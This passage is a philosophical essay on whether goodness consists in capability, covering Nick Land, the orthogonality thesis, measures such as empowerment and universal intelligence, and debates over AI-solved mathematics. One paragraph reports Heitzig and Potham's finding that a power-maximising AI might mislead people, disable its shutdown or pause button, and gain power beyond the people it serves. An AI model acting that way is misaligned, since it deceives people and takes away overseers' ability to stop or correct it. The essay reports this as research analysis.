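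In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that "more evolved" does not mean "better", because a person can agree that some conduct is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore also noticed that Spencer did not rely on evolution alone, but was a hedonist who believed that life is worth having only if it contains more pleasure than pain. Evolution can then be at most a measure of value, like the mercury in a thermometer, and only if more evolved conduct is always pleasanter on the whole. Moore thought this would be extremely difficult to prove.

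Moore's question about meaning does not rule out that good is the growth of power. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it turned out that it was. But chemists accepted that identity because it explained how water behaves. An identity between goodness and the growth of power would have to explain which things people confidently judge to be good, and it fits poorly with their judgments about the patient and about the empire that grows stronger while its subjects live in misery.

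The argument from history would work if someone good were directing history. Land has recently come close to saying this. He told Compact that more people are sensing a "directed historical process", and elsewhere he has linked this idea to divine providence, though he is not a conventional Christian. Spinoza, who identified God with nature, denied that either acts for a purpose. Providence also makes acceleration pointless, because Land thinks it heretical to suppose that anything could throw God's plan off course, and a plan that nothing can stop does not need human help. If the outcome is uncertain, people need a reason to want it besides the claim that it is coming.

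The direction of history is also hard to predict. In 1995 Land expected a great upheaval the following year, and his circle later had similar hopes for the Y2K computer bug. After Donald Trump returned to office, Land admitted that this was not the near future he had expected.

### Winning the competition

Some defenders think that winning a competition shows the winner is better, and do not care about history as a whole. T. H. Huxley replied that "fittest" only means fittest for the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the survivors might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. They would have outlasted orchids and people without becoming better than them. Spinoza similarly says that lasting longer does not make a thing more perfect.

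Land and Nietzsche both describe competitions that they think the wrong side won. Nietzsche complains that Christianity, a religion of the weak, made war on the strongest human type and bred tame people in its place. Land worries that cities attract talented people and cause them to have fewer children, so that selection works against intelligence. Both writers therefore judge the winners by a standard other than winning. Land can predict that intelligence will triumph in the end, but he would presumably still prefer intelligence to stupidity if that prediction turned out to be false.

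Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic against Land, argues that treating selection as the final test confuses winning with being right. In its example, from Jack London's novel *The Sea-Wolf*, the brutal, self-educated captain Wolf Larsen lectures his prisoners on the survival of the strong. His brother, Death Larsen, can barely read and has no philosophy, but he gets what he wants by bribery and sabotage. Wolf ends up blind, and this outcome doesn't prove either brother right about how to live.

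The essay also makes the more useful point that people can change the conditions of selection. In 1833 Britain banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. Before that, an owner who refused to hire young children risked losing business to those who did. The law changed which mills could survive. Nobody had to show that mills without young children were more competitive under the old rules, and it would have been odd to treat those rules as a neutral test of how to run a mill.

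The best defence of competition is that values which can't survive it have no effect. Suppose a country cares about music and leisure but won't maintain an army. If a neighbour that cares only about armies conquers it, there will be no more music or leisure. Land thinks the practical question is simply who will win, the people who put intelligence first or the people who don't. A supporter of this view can accept the British example and add that it worked because Parliament could enforce the law on every mill. No parliament has that power over all states, and none is likely to have it over the galaxy.

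People may need power to protect what they value, which is a good reason to care about power. Someone who loves music should want her country to have an army, or an ally with one. But needing power to keep music gives her no reason to value only power. If the country could survive only by abolishing music for good, she would lose what she wanted the army to protect. Values also make a difference before they lose out, as when a city enjoys three centuries of music before it is conquered.

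It is also uncertain whether competition must always decide what happens. Land holds that no part of human life stands outside Darwinian selection. He also describes governments that learn by imitating selection within their own borders, which lets them test ideas without being destroyed by the ones that fail. Taylor points out that these two beliefs are hard to reconcile. If such a government learned well enough, no rival could outcompete it, and nobody would gain much by leaving. Its choices, rather than selection, would then determine what happened. Few people would welcome a permanent world government, but if one is possible, competition is not inevitable.

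### What every aim requires

Land's remaining argument is that every aim needs capability, so capability is the real aim. The premise is nearly true. Pollack's examples are someone who must learn to read in order to read *Hamlet* and someone who needs a car to drive to Akron. But neither would be satisfied with just being able to read or owning the car. Almost every plan needs money too, but a miser who concludes that money is the purpose of life has misunderstood his plans.

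Land's claim that every final value began as a means may be true, but it does not repair the argument. Parents who loved their children raised more of them, and that may be why parents now love their children for their own sake. If so, evolution has produced final values, including love for one's children. This origin does not make that love less real than the drive to acquire resources, which evolution also produced. Pollack believes that only God could supply a purpose above nature. He adds that if there is no such purpose, he is free to choose his own aims, and he would choose the health and happiness of human societies over the growth of intelligence.

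The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012, challenges this view more directly. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom reasons that an agent can search for effective plans for any goal, so getting better at planning does not commit it to a particular goal. The usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. If such a machine could exist, greater intelligence does not guarantee better goals, and a universe could become both far more intelligent and worthless.

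Land doubts that a real superintelligence could keep a fixed goal. He thinks it would have to work on itself, and would therefore examine its goals as well as its methods. Evolution failed to keep human beings devoted to spreading their genes, and people who use contraception are evidence for his view. But they have not abandoned that goal in order to become more intelligent. They want careers, holidays, time with friends, or fewer children whom they can look after better. An intelligence that outgrew its original goal might end up with aims just as varied, and some of them might be terrible.

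Taylor disagrees with both Bostrom and Land. She thinks that goals and intelligence are connected, because consistency takes intelligence. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Avoiding every trap of this kind is a very hard computational problem, so more intelligent agents will tend to have more consistent preferences. But many different goals can be consistent. One machine could pursue paper clips as consistently as another pursues human happiness, and she sees no good reason to think that a paper clip machine is impossible. Her argument therefore qualifies Bostrom's thesis but does not establish Land's view.

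She does give Land's view some support. She thinks an AI that wanted people to flourish would agree with one that wanted paper clips about most things for the next million years or so. Both would turn much of the Earth into computing machinery, harvest the sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. If so, final aims would have little effect for a very long time. But the two would agree this closely only if the friendly AI did not mind what happened to the Earth's present inhabitants, or was sure it could give them something as good. Otherwise, they might want to build the same things but would treat those inhabitants differently.

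The argument from the intelligence pill is harder to dismiss. Values that a person has thought about are usually better than values she has not, and someone who refuses ever to think about her values is in a poor position to defend them. But trusting thought as a guide to what is right assumes that there is something for it to find out, and it does not make thinking the goal. Taylor, who says she would take the pill, thinks that a commitment to thinking is compatible with wanting other things, such as friends. The argument is also about making Gandhi himself wiser, so it gives him no reason to let a more intelligent machine take his place, just as Spinoza's horse has no reason to turn into a man.

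The founders of e/acc also seem to want more than intelligence. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they tell readers not to worry about creating "zombies", intelligent systems with no conscious experience, because these would lose out to conscious ones. They offer no evidence for this prediction. If the growth of intelligence were all that mattered, the reassurance would be unnecessary, because a galaxy of brilliant machines would be just as good if none of them felt anything.

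## How capability could be measured, and what each measure leaves out

Anyone who judges societies, people or machines by their capability needs a way to measure it. Astronomers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several measures, mostly for purposes unrelated to deciding what is good. A supporter of the capability view could use any of them.

### Energy use

The Kardashev scale, which some supporters of e/acc use to track progress, dates from 1964. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev was considering how to detect signals from other civilisations, and he sorted them into three types by the power at their disposal. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

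K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. A Type I civilisation uses 10¹⁶ watts, a Type II 10²⁶ (roughly the output of a star) and a Type III 10³⁶ (roughly that of a galaxy). People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The base-10 logarithm of that number is 13.3, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a K of 0.73. Doubling the world's energy use would add only 0.03 to K, and reaching Type I would take about 500 times as much power as people use today.

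The formula leaves out what the energy does. If a town replaces its 60-watt bulbs with equally bright 9-watt ones, the residents see as well as before and pay less, but energy use falls. A war that burns fuel and forces people to rebuild their cities can raise energy use. Over many centuries energy use has risen along with what people can do, so it may be a fair measure of capability on that scale, but it is a poor guide to which of two towns has better lighting.

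An obvious fix is to count useful work instead of energy. Engineers can measure how much light a lamp gives and how much soil a tractor turns, but to add the two together, someone has to decide how much ploughing is worth an evening's light.

### Counting options

Since capability is the power to bring about outcomes, one could simply count the outcomes that an agent can bring about. The best-known argument for counting comes from Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They wanted to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, and they proved that three plausible conditions leave only one way to do it. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, states the conditions formally. In words, they are:

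1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only take the bus has no more choice than someone who can only take the train.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

If the ranking is also transitive, one set offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when it has at least as many options.

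A small case shows how the proof works. {bus} and {train} are equal by condition 1. Adding a bicycle to both keeps them equal by condition 3, so {bus, bicycle} equals {train, bicycle}. Swapping one option at a time like this shows that all pairs are equal. {bus, train} ranks above {bus} by condition 2, and adding the bicycle to both preserves that order, so {bus, train, bicycle} ranks above {bus, bicycle}. Every set of three therefore ranks above every set of two, and the same reasoning extends to larger sets.

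Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle", and condition 3 is the easiest to doubt. Suppose one traveller can use only a train and another only a blue car, and then both gain the use of a red car. By condition 3 they still have equal freedom, yet a train and a car seem to offer more choice than two cars of different colours. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed grouping similar options and counting the groups. Somebody then has to decide which options are similar, and colour matters to a taxi firm whose licence requires black cars.

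Worthless options also make capability hard to measure. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of adding a second car that is much like the first except for a defective gearbox. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2020) uses an insurance example. A customer can have a policy for free, and the insurer then also lets her buy the same policy for £1, £2, and so on up to £99. She now has a hundred options instead of one, but she is no better off, because no rational person would pick any of the new ones.

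According to Gustafsson, Hurka disagrees and holds that even clearly worse options add value. Hurka regards agency as an ideal, and thinks a person who picks one thing and turns down ten others has decided more than a person who had nothing to turn down. This argument has some force when the rejected options are careers, but very little when they are 99 prices for a policy that is also available for free.

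Gustafsson goes further and argues that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value at all. His argument compares the choices that different sets offer:

1. {free policy} is as good as {free policy, buy, go without}, because the added options are ones that nobody could sensibly take.
2. {free policy, buy, go without} is at least as good as {buy, go without}, because taking an option away cannot improve a choice.
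3. {buy, go without} is better than {buy}, because reasonable people could decide either way.
4. So {free policy} offers better freedom of choice than {buy}. But neither set offers any choice, so neither can offer a better one.

Someone who believes that choice has intrinsic value can avoid the contradiction by agreeing with Hurka about step 1. Jones and Sugden, who found a similar paradox earlier, think people confuse the value of having options that suit different reasonable preferences with the value of making significant choices. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns when we consider the two values combined. None of this affects the instrumental value of options, which usually help people get what they want.

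Another approach is to rate a set of options by its best member. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a graduate, Jill, whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this standard, a society that lets her be only an engineer is as good for her as one that opens every profession to her. Foster also discusses a compromise for when Jill does not yet know what she will want, which rates her options by how well they would serve each of the preferences she may turn out to have. If every logically possible preference is equally likely, this method can give the same ranking as counting the options. Counting therefore looks neutral but fits a case in which Jill is as likely to want a useless option as a useful one.

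One comparison needs no such assumptions. If Jill can do everything her brother can do and more, she has the larger set whatever anyone wants. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, support this kind of comparison with a result about rules for collective decisions under which nobody gains by lying about their preferences. Given a mild assumption about what people might prefer, they prove that replacing one such rule with another makes some people better off and nobody worse off exactly when it adds options to some people's menus and removes none from anyone's. But the method can't rank two sets when neither contains the other, which is true of most pairs, such as {bus, train} and {bicycle, ferry}. Basteck and Lojkine also separate a person's influence over her own outcomes from her power over other people's, whereas a plain count of what a dictator can bring about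 includes both.

### Empowerment

Counting treats an outcome as either available or not, but actions often have uncertain results. In 2005 the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which allows for this. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next:

E = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action, S′ is the later state, and I is the number of bits an observer learns about the action by seeing that state. E is the maximum value of I over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. If every action has one certain result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

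Consider a robot in a room divided into a three-by-three grid. At each step it can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Starting square | Squares within one step | Empowerment | Squares within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 2.00 bits | 7 | 2.81 bits |
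| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |

A robot that maximises empowerment therefore heads for the centre. If the floor were so slippery that every move sent it to a random square, its empowerment would be zero even though it could end up anywhere, because its actions would not affect where it landed.

The case for measuring empowerment is that it helps with so many aims. According to the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, simulated agents whose only goal was empowerment have learned to use keys, escape predators and walk. The essay also argues that a safe AI could simply increase people's empowerment, without needing a detailed model of human values.

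The measure can still go badly wrong. In the original version, S′ was what the agent later senses, so standing in front of a mirror would score well because every gesture shows up in it. Later researchers replaced sensations with states of the world. Another problem is that a person is physically able to type any series of keystrokes, including one that would give her control of a fortune in cryptocurrency. A simple calculation therefore counts the money as already hers, though she has no way of finding the right sequence.

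Better models of the agent may fix these design faults. Differences that don't matter are harder to deal with. Suppose a prisoner has a combination lock with four dials that isn't attached to anything. He can set it in 10,000 ways, which is 13.3 bits, while a woman deciding whether to walk out of an open door has one bit. Over a longer period she scores higher, because the door leads to many other places. But each extra dial gives the prisoner another 3.3 bits, so with enough dials he overtakes her again. It would be sensible to treat all the lock's settings as a single state, since nobody cares which one it is in, but that relies on knowing what people care about.

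### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, proposed a measure in 2007 that concerns how well an agent does and not how many states it can reach. They imagine testing it in every environment that a computer could simulate. Each environment gives out rewards, and the agent's score there, V, is the total reward it can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its scores:

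Υ = Σ 2^(−C) × V

C is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complex ones.

Suppose there were only three environments. The first rewards always pressing left and takes 3 bits to describe, the second rewards alternating left and right and takes 5, and the third rewards a longer pattern and takes 10. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A machine that can only press left scores 0.125. A machine that succeeds in the other two environments but fails in the first scores about 0.032, so the machine that can only press left is rated almost four times as intelligent.

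A machine could not score well across the full range of environments with a single trick. But its score also depends on how much weight each environment gets, which is based on the length of the shortest program that describes it. That length depends on the programming language, and a language with a one-word command for chess would give chess a great deal of weight. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, so researchers can only approximate the measure.

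Legg and Hutter were defining intelligence, not goodness, and treating all goals alike is an advantage for that purpose. An environment that rewards a machine for spreading malaria is hardly longer to describe than one that rewards it for curing malaria, and a machine with a high score would do well in either. Anyone using the formula to measure value would have to give the cure more weight, for reasons unrelated to program length.

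### Softly maximising human power

In August 2025 Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure of power for AI systems to promote, and explained what each part of it is for. They define a person's power as her ability to reach a wide range of possible goals:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that she reaches goal g if she tries, and the sum covers every goal she might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and in these examples it is 2. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit of power. Someone who must choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, can get any given outcome with a probability of at most ½, so her power is log₂(4 × ¼), or zero. An AI system that maximises W therefore has a reason to make the world more predictable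 for her.

Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power at a given moment by having the AI, in effect, reduce the sum of 1/2^W over everyone, where W is a person's power in bits. Two people with one bit each contribute ½ apiece, for a total of 1. If the AI took away one person's last choice, that person's contribution would rise to 1, and the total would exceed 1 even if the other person gained a million options.

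| Design choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Include all possible goals without guessing which ones a person has | Preferences change and are hard to identify |
| Allow for people's mistakes and limited knowledge | The AI gains by informing people and by not swamping them with options |
| Favour reliable results | The AI gains by reducing uncertainty |
| Give most weight to people with little power | The AI should not concentrate power in a few hands |
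| Count later power as well as present power, and prefer it to be steady | The AI should not sacrifice one period for another |
| Maximise softly, choosing better actions more often but not always the best | The AI can explore, and is less likely to wreck aspects of power that the measure misses |

An experiment tested the idea in a simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from the square she wanted to reach. The AI did not know her goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of her way. This is encouraging, but the world was tiny and contained only one person.

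Heitzig and Potham also found less welcome behaviour in other situations they analysed. The AI might mislead people about how others will act if the false beliefs would leave the people it misleads with more power. It might disable a button that destroys it, or even one that pauses it, if it thinks it is very helpful. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. They are unsure whether all these effects are undesirable, since the AI would cause them only when doing so increases total human power.

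The measure is also an awkward fit for people who want fewer options. Someone who takes a monastic vow or sells a family home gives up choices on purpose. The AI would ask them to confirm an irreversible request before carrying it out, and in one simple model it asks twice. It would obey in the end, because otherwise they would not have had that choice. The delay seems tolerable, but the AI treats the decision as a loss of power, while the person may think power is worth having because it lets them make such decisions.

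### Where values come in

Heitzig and Potham avoid judging people's goals, but their formula still depends on value judgements. It favours equality and reliability, and it counts the power of humans but not of machines. Nick Land would presumably reject all three preferences, and the mathematics could not prove him wrong. Watts, options or bits can be counted without deciding what matters, but the total then includes waste heat, overpriced insurance and dials that serve no purpose. Excluding these also requires a value judgement, which counting cannot provide. Sen makes such a judgement openly by defining capabilities as real freedoms to do and be what people have reason to value.

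This matters little to someone who uses capability only as a rough measure of value, but it is a serious problem for someone who thinks value consists in capability. The second person must measure capability to tell which of two situations is better, but cannot measure it without first judging which abilities are worth having.

A rough measure can also stop working once people make it a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in 1975 that statistical patterns in the economy tended to break down when governments relied on them for control. For example, a caretaker whose pay depends on a room's thermometer reading has a reason to hold a match under the bulb instead of heating the room.

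### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

Mathematicians now face a case of this kind. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The work took thousands of AI agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* notes that the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation mathematicians usually give. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They argued that companies using famous problems as benchmarks are harming the subject.

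According to KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026), they argue that famous problems served as landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new method that other people could study and use. A solution was good evidence of new understanding because people had no other way to reach it. A machine can now supply the solution without anyone gaining the understanding. One signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compares this to reaching the summit of Everest by air, as Bradford's passenger does.

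Understanding can also grow without a solution, and a count of solved problems would leave out that growth. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, and then 6 and 6. He found that *n*th powers always lead to a constant sequence. He never proved the theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he met it in class.

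Gowers nevertheless did not sign. He agrees that mathematics is in crisis, but he thinks mathematicians have different aims. Some work on problems in order to understand mathematics, while others, including him, want above all to solve problems and seek understanding in order to do so. He does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. His objection matters because the declaration's argument treats solved problems as a proxy for understanding, and a correct proof is not a proxy for someone who wants to know whether a statement is true.

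Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes the bolder case that people should welcome useful truths whether or not they understand them, in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He calls understanding, in a sense, a luxury. He points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and that some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. He also gives the example of finding a ship's longitude, once a great scientific challenge, which he says nobody regrets leaving to satellites.

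Nguyen is right that an answer can be valuable without an explanation. An engineer who needs to know whether a method always works can use a computer-checked proof, even if nobody can follow it. The longitude example is less helpful to him, because sailors wanted to know their position and satellites provide it. Many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and a bare proof may not help them. June Huh, another signatory, says in *Fields Medalist June Huh questions AI’s ability* (Korea JoongAng Daily) that a major solution matters because it allows people to ask the next question. He accepts that an answer from AI could do this too, but he worries that papers will appear faster than anyone can read them.

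The proxy also had problems before AI. M. Levent Doğan, who responded to the declaration alongside Nguyen, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have long judged people by how many papers they publish. He thinks it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Hiring committees have used publications as a sign of ability, and Baker (2026) says in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that such measures are now quickly becoming less reliable signs of what they stood for.

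Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that "motivated explanations" should earn the kind of academic credit that mathematicians have traditionally received for new proofs. That would reward something closer to understanding, but people and machines would soon learn to write explanations that appeal to the committees awarding the credit. A committee could guard against this by giving an explanation to students and testing whether they can use its idea on a problem it does not mention.

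## The objection that capability is one good among several

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* contrasts pluralists, who believe in several ultimate values, with monists, who believe in only one. Anyone who thinks that value consists in capability is a monist. Pluralists can agree that capability is good, but they think that happiness, justice, knowledge and friendship are good too, and not just because of any power they bring. They think that people may regret giving up one good for another, just as a mathematician who wants both proofs and understanding may regret having to choose between them.

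### Two worlds with equal power

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross defended pluralism in *The Right and the Good* (1930) by comparing pairs of imaginary worlds. In one pair, both worlds contain the same amount of pleasure, but people are virtuous in one and vicious in the other. Ross thought anyone would prefer the virtuous world, so pleasure could not be the only good. In another pair, the worlds contain equal virtue and happiness, but the happiness goes to virtuous people in one and to wicked people in the other. He arrived at four goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* lists as virtue, knowledge, pleasure and justice, by which he meant happiness in proportion to virtue.

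The same method works for capability. Suppose that people in two worlds have the same machines, skills and energy supplies and can do exactly the same things. In one world, a million people have a constant dull ache that never stops them doing anything. Or each world has a thousand people in prison, but in one they are murderers and in the other they are innocent people whom the murderers framed. Or people in one world know how their universe began, while people in the other believe a myth about it, with no effect on what anyone can do. Most people would say in each case that one world is better, though the two are equal in capability.

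The argument works only if the ache is harmless and the knowledge useless. Pain usually stops people doing things and knowledge usually helps them, so a supporter of the capability view could otherwise explain the preference by a difference in capability. Hurka accepts that pain often accompanies disrupted functioning, but he questions whether pain in itself is contrary to good functioning.

If value depended on capability alone, two worlds with equal capability would always be equally good. Anyone who accepts even one of the three judgements must therefore accept that something besides capability matters. Nick Land could reject all three, but he would then have to say that the ache makes no difference. He might also dismiss the judgements as human tastes. The philosopher C. A. Campbell made a similar suggestion, explaining the value of everything except virtue by what people like. In *The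 Nature of Goodness*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives, Ross objects that knowledge would then have been bad whenever people disliked it.

The comparisons do not show how much weight to give each consideration. One person might think that a unit of suffering cancels a thousand units of capability, and another that it cancels a thousandth of one, yet both would prefer the world without the ache. So would someone who ranks worlds by capability and considers suffering only to break a tie. The comparisons give this person no reason to doubt that capability is the main criterion of the good.

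To test the view that capability always comes before other goods, we have to compare worlds that differ in capability. Suppose a new material would let everyone open jars slightly faster, but making it would give a million people a dull ache for life, without reducing what they can do. If capability always comes first, the world with the new material is better. Hardly anyone would believe this, so capability does not have absolute priority, though it could still have a great deal of weight.

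Ross made this kind of mistake about virtue. He held that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes a world full of pain better than a joyful one with one more minor sin. One of Ross's arguments was that people often feel a duty to become better but rarely feel a duty to enjoy themselves. Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, replies that a person could accept this and still deny that virtue is infinitely more valuable than pleasure.

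Ross later saw that if virtue and pleasure were on one scale, enough pleasure for enough people would outweigh a little virtue. He could not believe this, so he concluded that virtue and pleasure are good in different senses. He thought that virtue deserves admiration, while other people's innocent pleasure only deserves our satisfaction. A supporter of the capability view could likewise try to argue that capability is good in a different sense from other goods. But how much people admire a powerful person depends heavily on what that person does with the power.

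### Goods that conflict

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that basic goods such as liberty, equality and justice conflict, so no society could have all of them in full. If he was right, greater capability can resolve some conflicts between goods but not all of them. A town that can afford either a school or a hospital can build both once it is richer. But a judge cannot show mercy to a thief and also give him the whole sentence he deserves, however large the court's budget. Berlin also insisted that people who give up some liberty for the sake of equality have lost something, even if they chose well.

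When goods conflict people have to compare them, and sometimes no ranking seems right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a case from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. It leads to what philosophers call the small-improvement argument:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
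2. The legal career would be better with a slightly higher salary.
3. Even with the higher salary, it would not be better than the musical career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, the higher salary would make the legal career better than the musical one. By step 3, it does not.
5. So neither of the original careers is better, and they are not equally good either.

Suppose that neither a legal career nor a musical career is better than the other, and that this would still be true if the legal career paid slightly more. If the legal career scores 70, the musical career must also score 70, since any other score would rank one above the other. But the better-paid legal career would score 71, which would wrongly rank it above the musical career. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

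Raz concluded that such options cannot be compared. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that two things can be "on a par", a fourth way to compare besides better, worse and equal. She thinks neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

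Her argument resembles an old puzzle in which a man loses one hair at a time. No single loss seems to make him bald, yet he ends up bald, so reasoning from small steps is risky. Boot sides with Raz. *The small improvement argument* (2008) offers a third explanation, that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. The claim that the lawyer's career is better may be neither true nor false, like the claim that a man with thin hair is bald.

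All three accounts are a problem for someone who wants to rank lives by a single precise score. She could reply that the careers do have an exact ranking, but people know too little to see it. Still, the small-improvement argument does not prove pluralism, because law and music might be two ways of exercising ability that no one can rank. Pluralism also allows some comparisons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rodin was a better artist than Salieri, although Salieri was the better composer.

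Raz also thinks that some goods depend on people's refusal to put a price on them. Suppose a stranger offers a woman a large sum to leave her husband for a month, and she is indignant. Raz's explanation is that a person has to regard companionship and money as incommensurable to be capable of companionship at all. He does not say that companionship is worth more than money, because people who chose the money would then be acting against reason, and he thinks they may live well in other ways. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on conventions such as marriage. If Raz is right, someone who would leave her husband for a month for a large enough gain in capability has already lost the capacity for companionship, and the gain cannot restore it.

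### The capability approach

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which is a form of pluralism despite its name. Robeyns writes in *Capability ethics* (2012) that the approach starts from "functionings", the things people do and are, such as voting, caring for a child or being well nourished. In this approach, a capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Sen contrasts a person who fasts with one who starves. Both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat.

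A person has a real opportunity only if she has the necessary abilities and her surroundings allow her to use them. To read, she needs literacy and adequate eyesight, but also a text in a language she knows and enough safety to sit down with it. It also matters which opportunities she can have together. A poor single parent might be able to take a job that feeds the family, or to stay at home and look after the children, but not both. A list of her separate opportunities would include each of them without showing that she can't have both.

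Functionings include taking drugs and belonging to a criminal network, so having more of them is not always better. Sen therefore concentrates on the lives that people have reason to value. He thinks people should work out which lives these are by reasoning in public and listening to outsiders as well as neighbours. He also denies that any one value always outranks the others, or that capabilities are all that matters. A human rights campaigner may risk her own well-being for her cause, and Sen thinks her ability to pursue it can still matter.

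Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that justice requires a minimum level of each for everyone, however able they are, simply because they are human. In her view, having plenty of one does not make up for having too little of another.

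Nussbaum does not give people scores, but hypothetical scores can illustrate how a threshold differs from a total. Suppose the minimum is 5 in each of the ten areas. Anna has 5 in every area, for a total of 50. Ben has 10 in nine areas but 0 in bodily integrity, because he can't walk home without being attacked, for a total of 90. Ben is doing far better by the total, but by Nussbaum's standard his society has failed him and not Anna.

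Sen and Nussbaum agree with the capability view that what people can do matters in itself, and not only for the pleasure or income it brings. But they speak of capabilities in the plural, and they need some way to tell which ones are worth having. Robeyns describes their approach as a framework, not yet a complete ethical theory. Nussbaum's list sets out what people are entitled to at a minimum, but it doesn't cover what a society should do once it has met every minimum.

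### A means to everything

A supporter of the capability view can accept that there are several goods and still argue that capability should come first in practice, because people disagree about which aims are best. The philosopher John Rawls dealt with a similar disagreement in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by listing "primary goods", things a rational person wants whatever else she wants. They include liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social basis of self-respect, and he also mentions natural ones such as health and intelligence. Capability seems to belong on any such list, since people with aims as different as a nun's, a gambler's and a biologist's can all use good health and a reliable railway. A planner who doesn't know whose aims are best could therefore make everyone more capable and leave them to pursue their own aims.

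Capability is a better all-purpose measure than income, because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need much more money than her neighbour to get around the same town. Comparing what each of them can do would show this difference, which their incomes don't reflect.

Rawls, however, used primary goods to judge whether a society treats its members justly, not to judge which society or life is best. In general, he would not let a society trade its members' basic liberties for greater wealth. A means to every end also serves bad ends. If a railway helps a fraudster reach his victims, the planner can't say whether that was an improvement without judging the fraudster's aims. More capability also matters less to people who already have enough for what they want to do. For example, two friends who spend every afternoon talking may need a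 kettle for their tea, but a better kettle would add little to their friendship.

### Other goods as abilities

A more ambitious defender denies that the other goods are separate from capability. Knowledge comes from using reason successfully. Friendship draws on the ability to understand another person and stay loyal to them, and virtue draws on the ability to see what a situation requires and do it. Aristotle thought that pleasure completes an activity that is going well. If all the other goods consist in using abilities well, Ross's worlds differ only in how well people use their abilities.

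Hurka thinks philosophers can unify some of the goods. Knowledge and achievement both involve a match between a mind and the world. A person who knows something has fitted her beliefs to the world, and a person who achieves something has made the world fit her aims. A loving relationship may be a combination of intense enjoyment, deep knowledge of another person, long-term aims that reach beyond oneself, and virtue, rather than a separate good.

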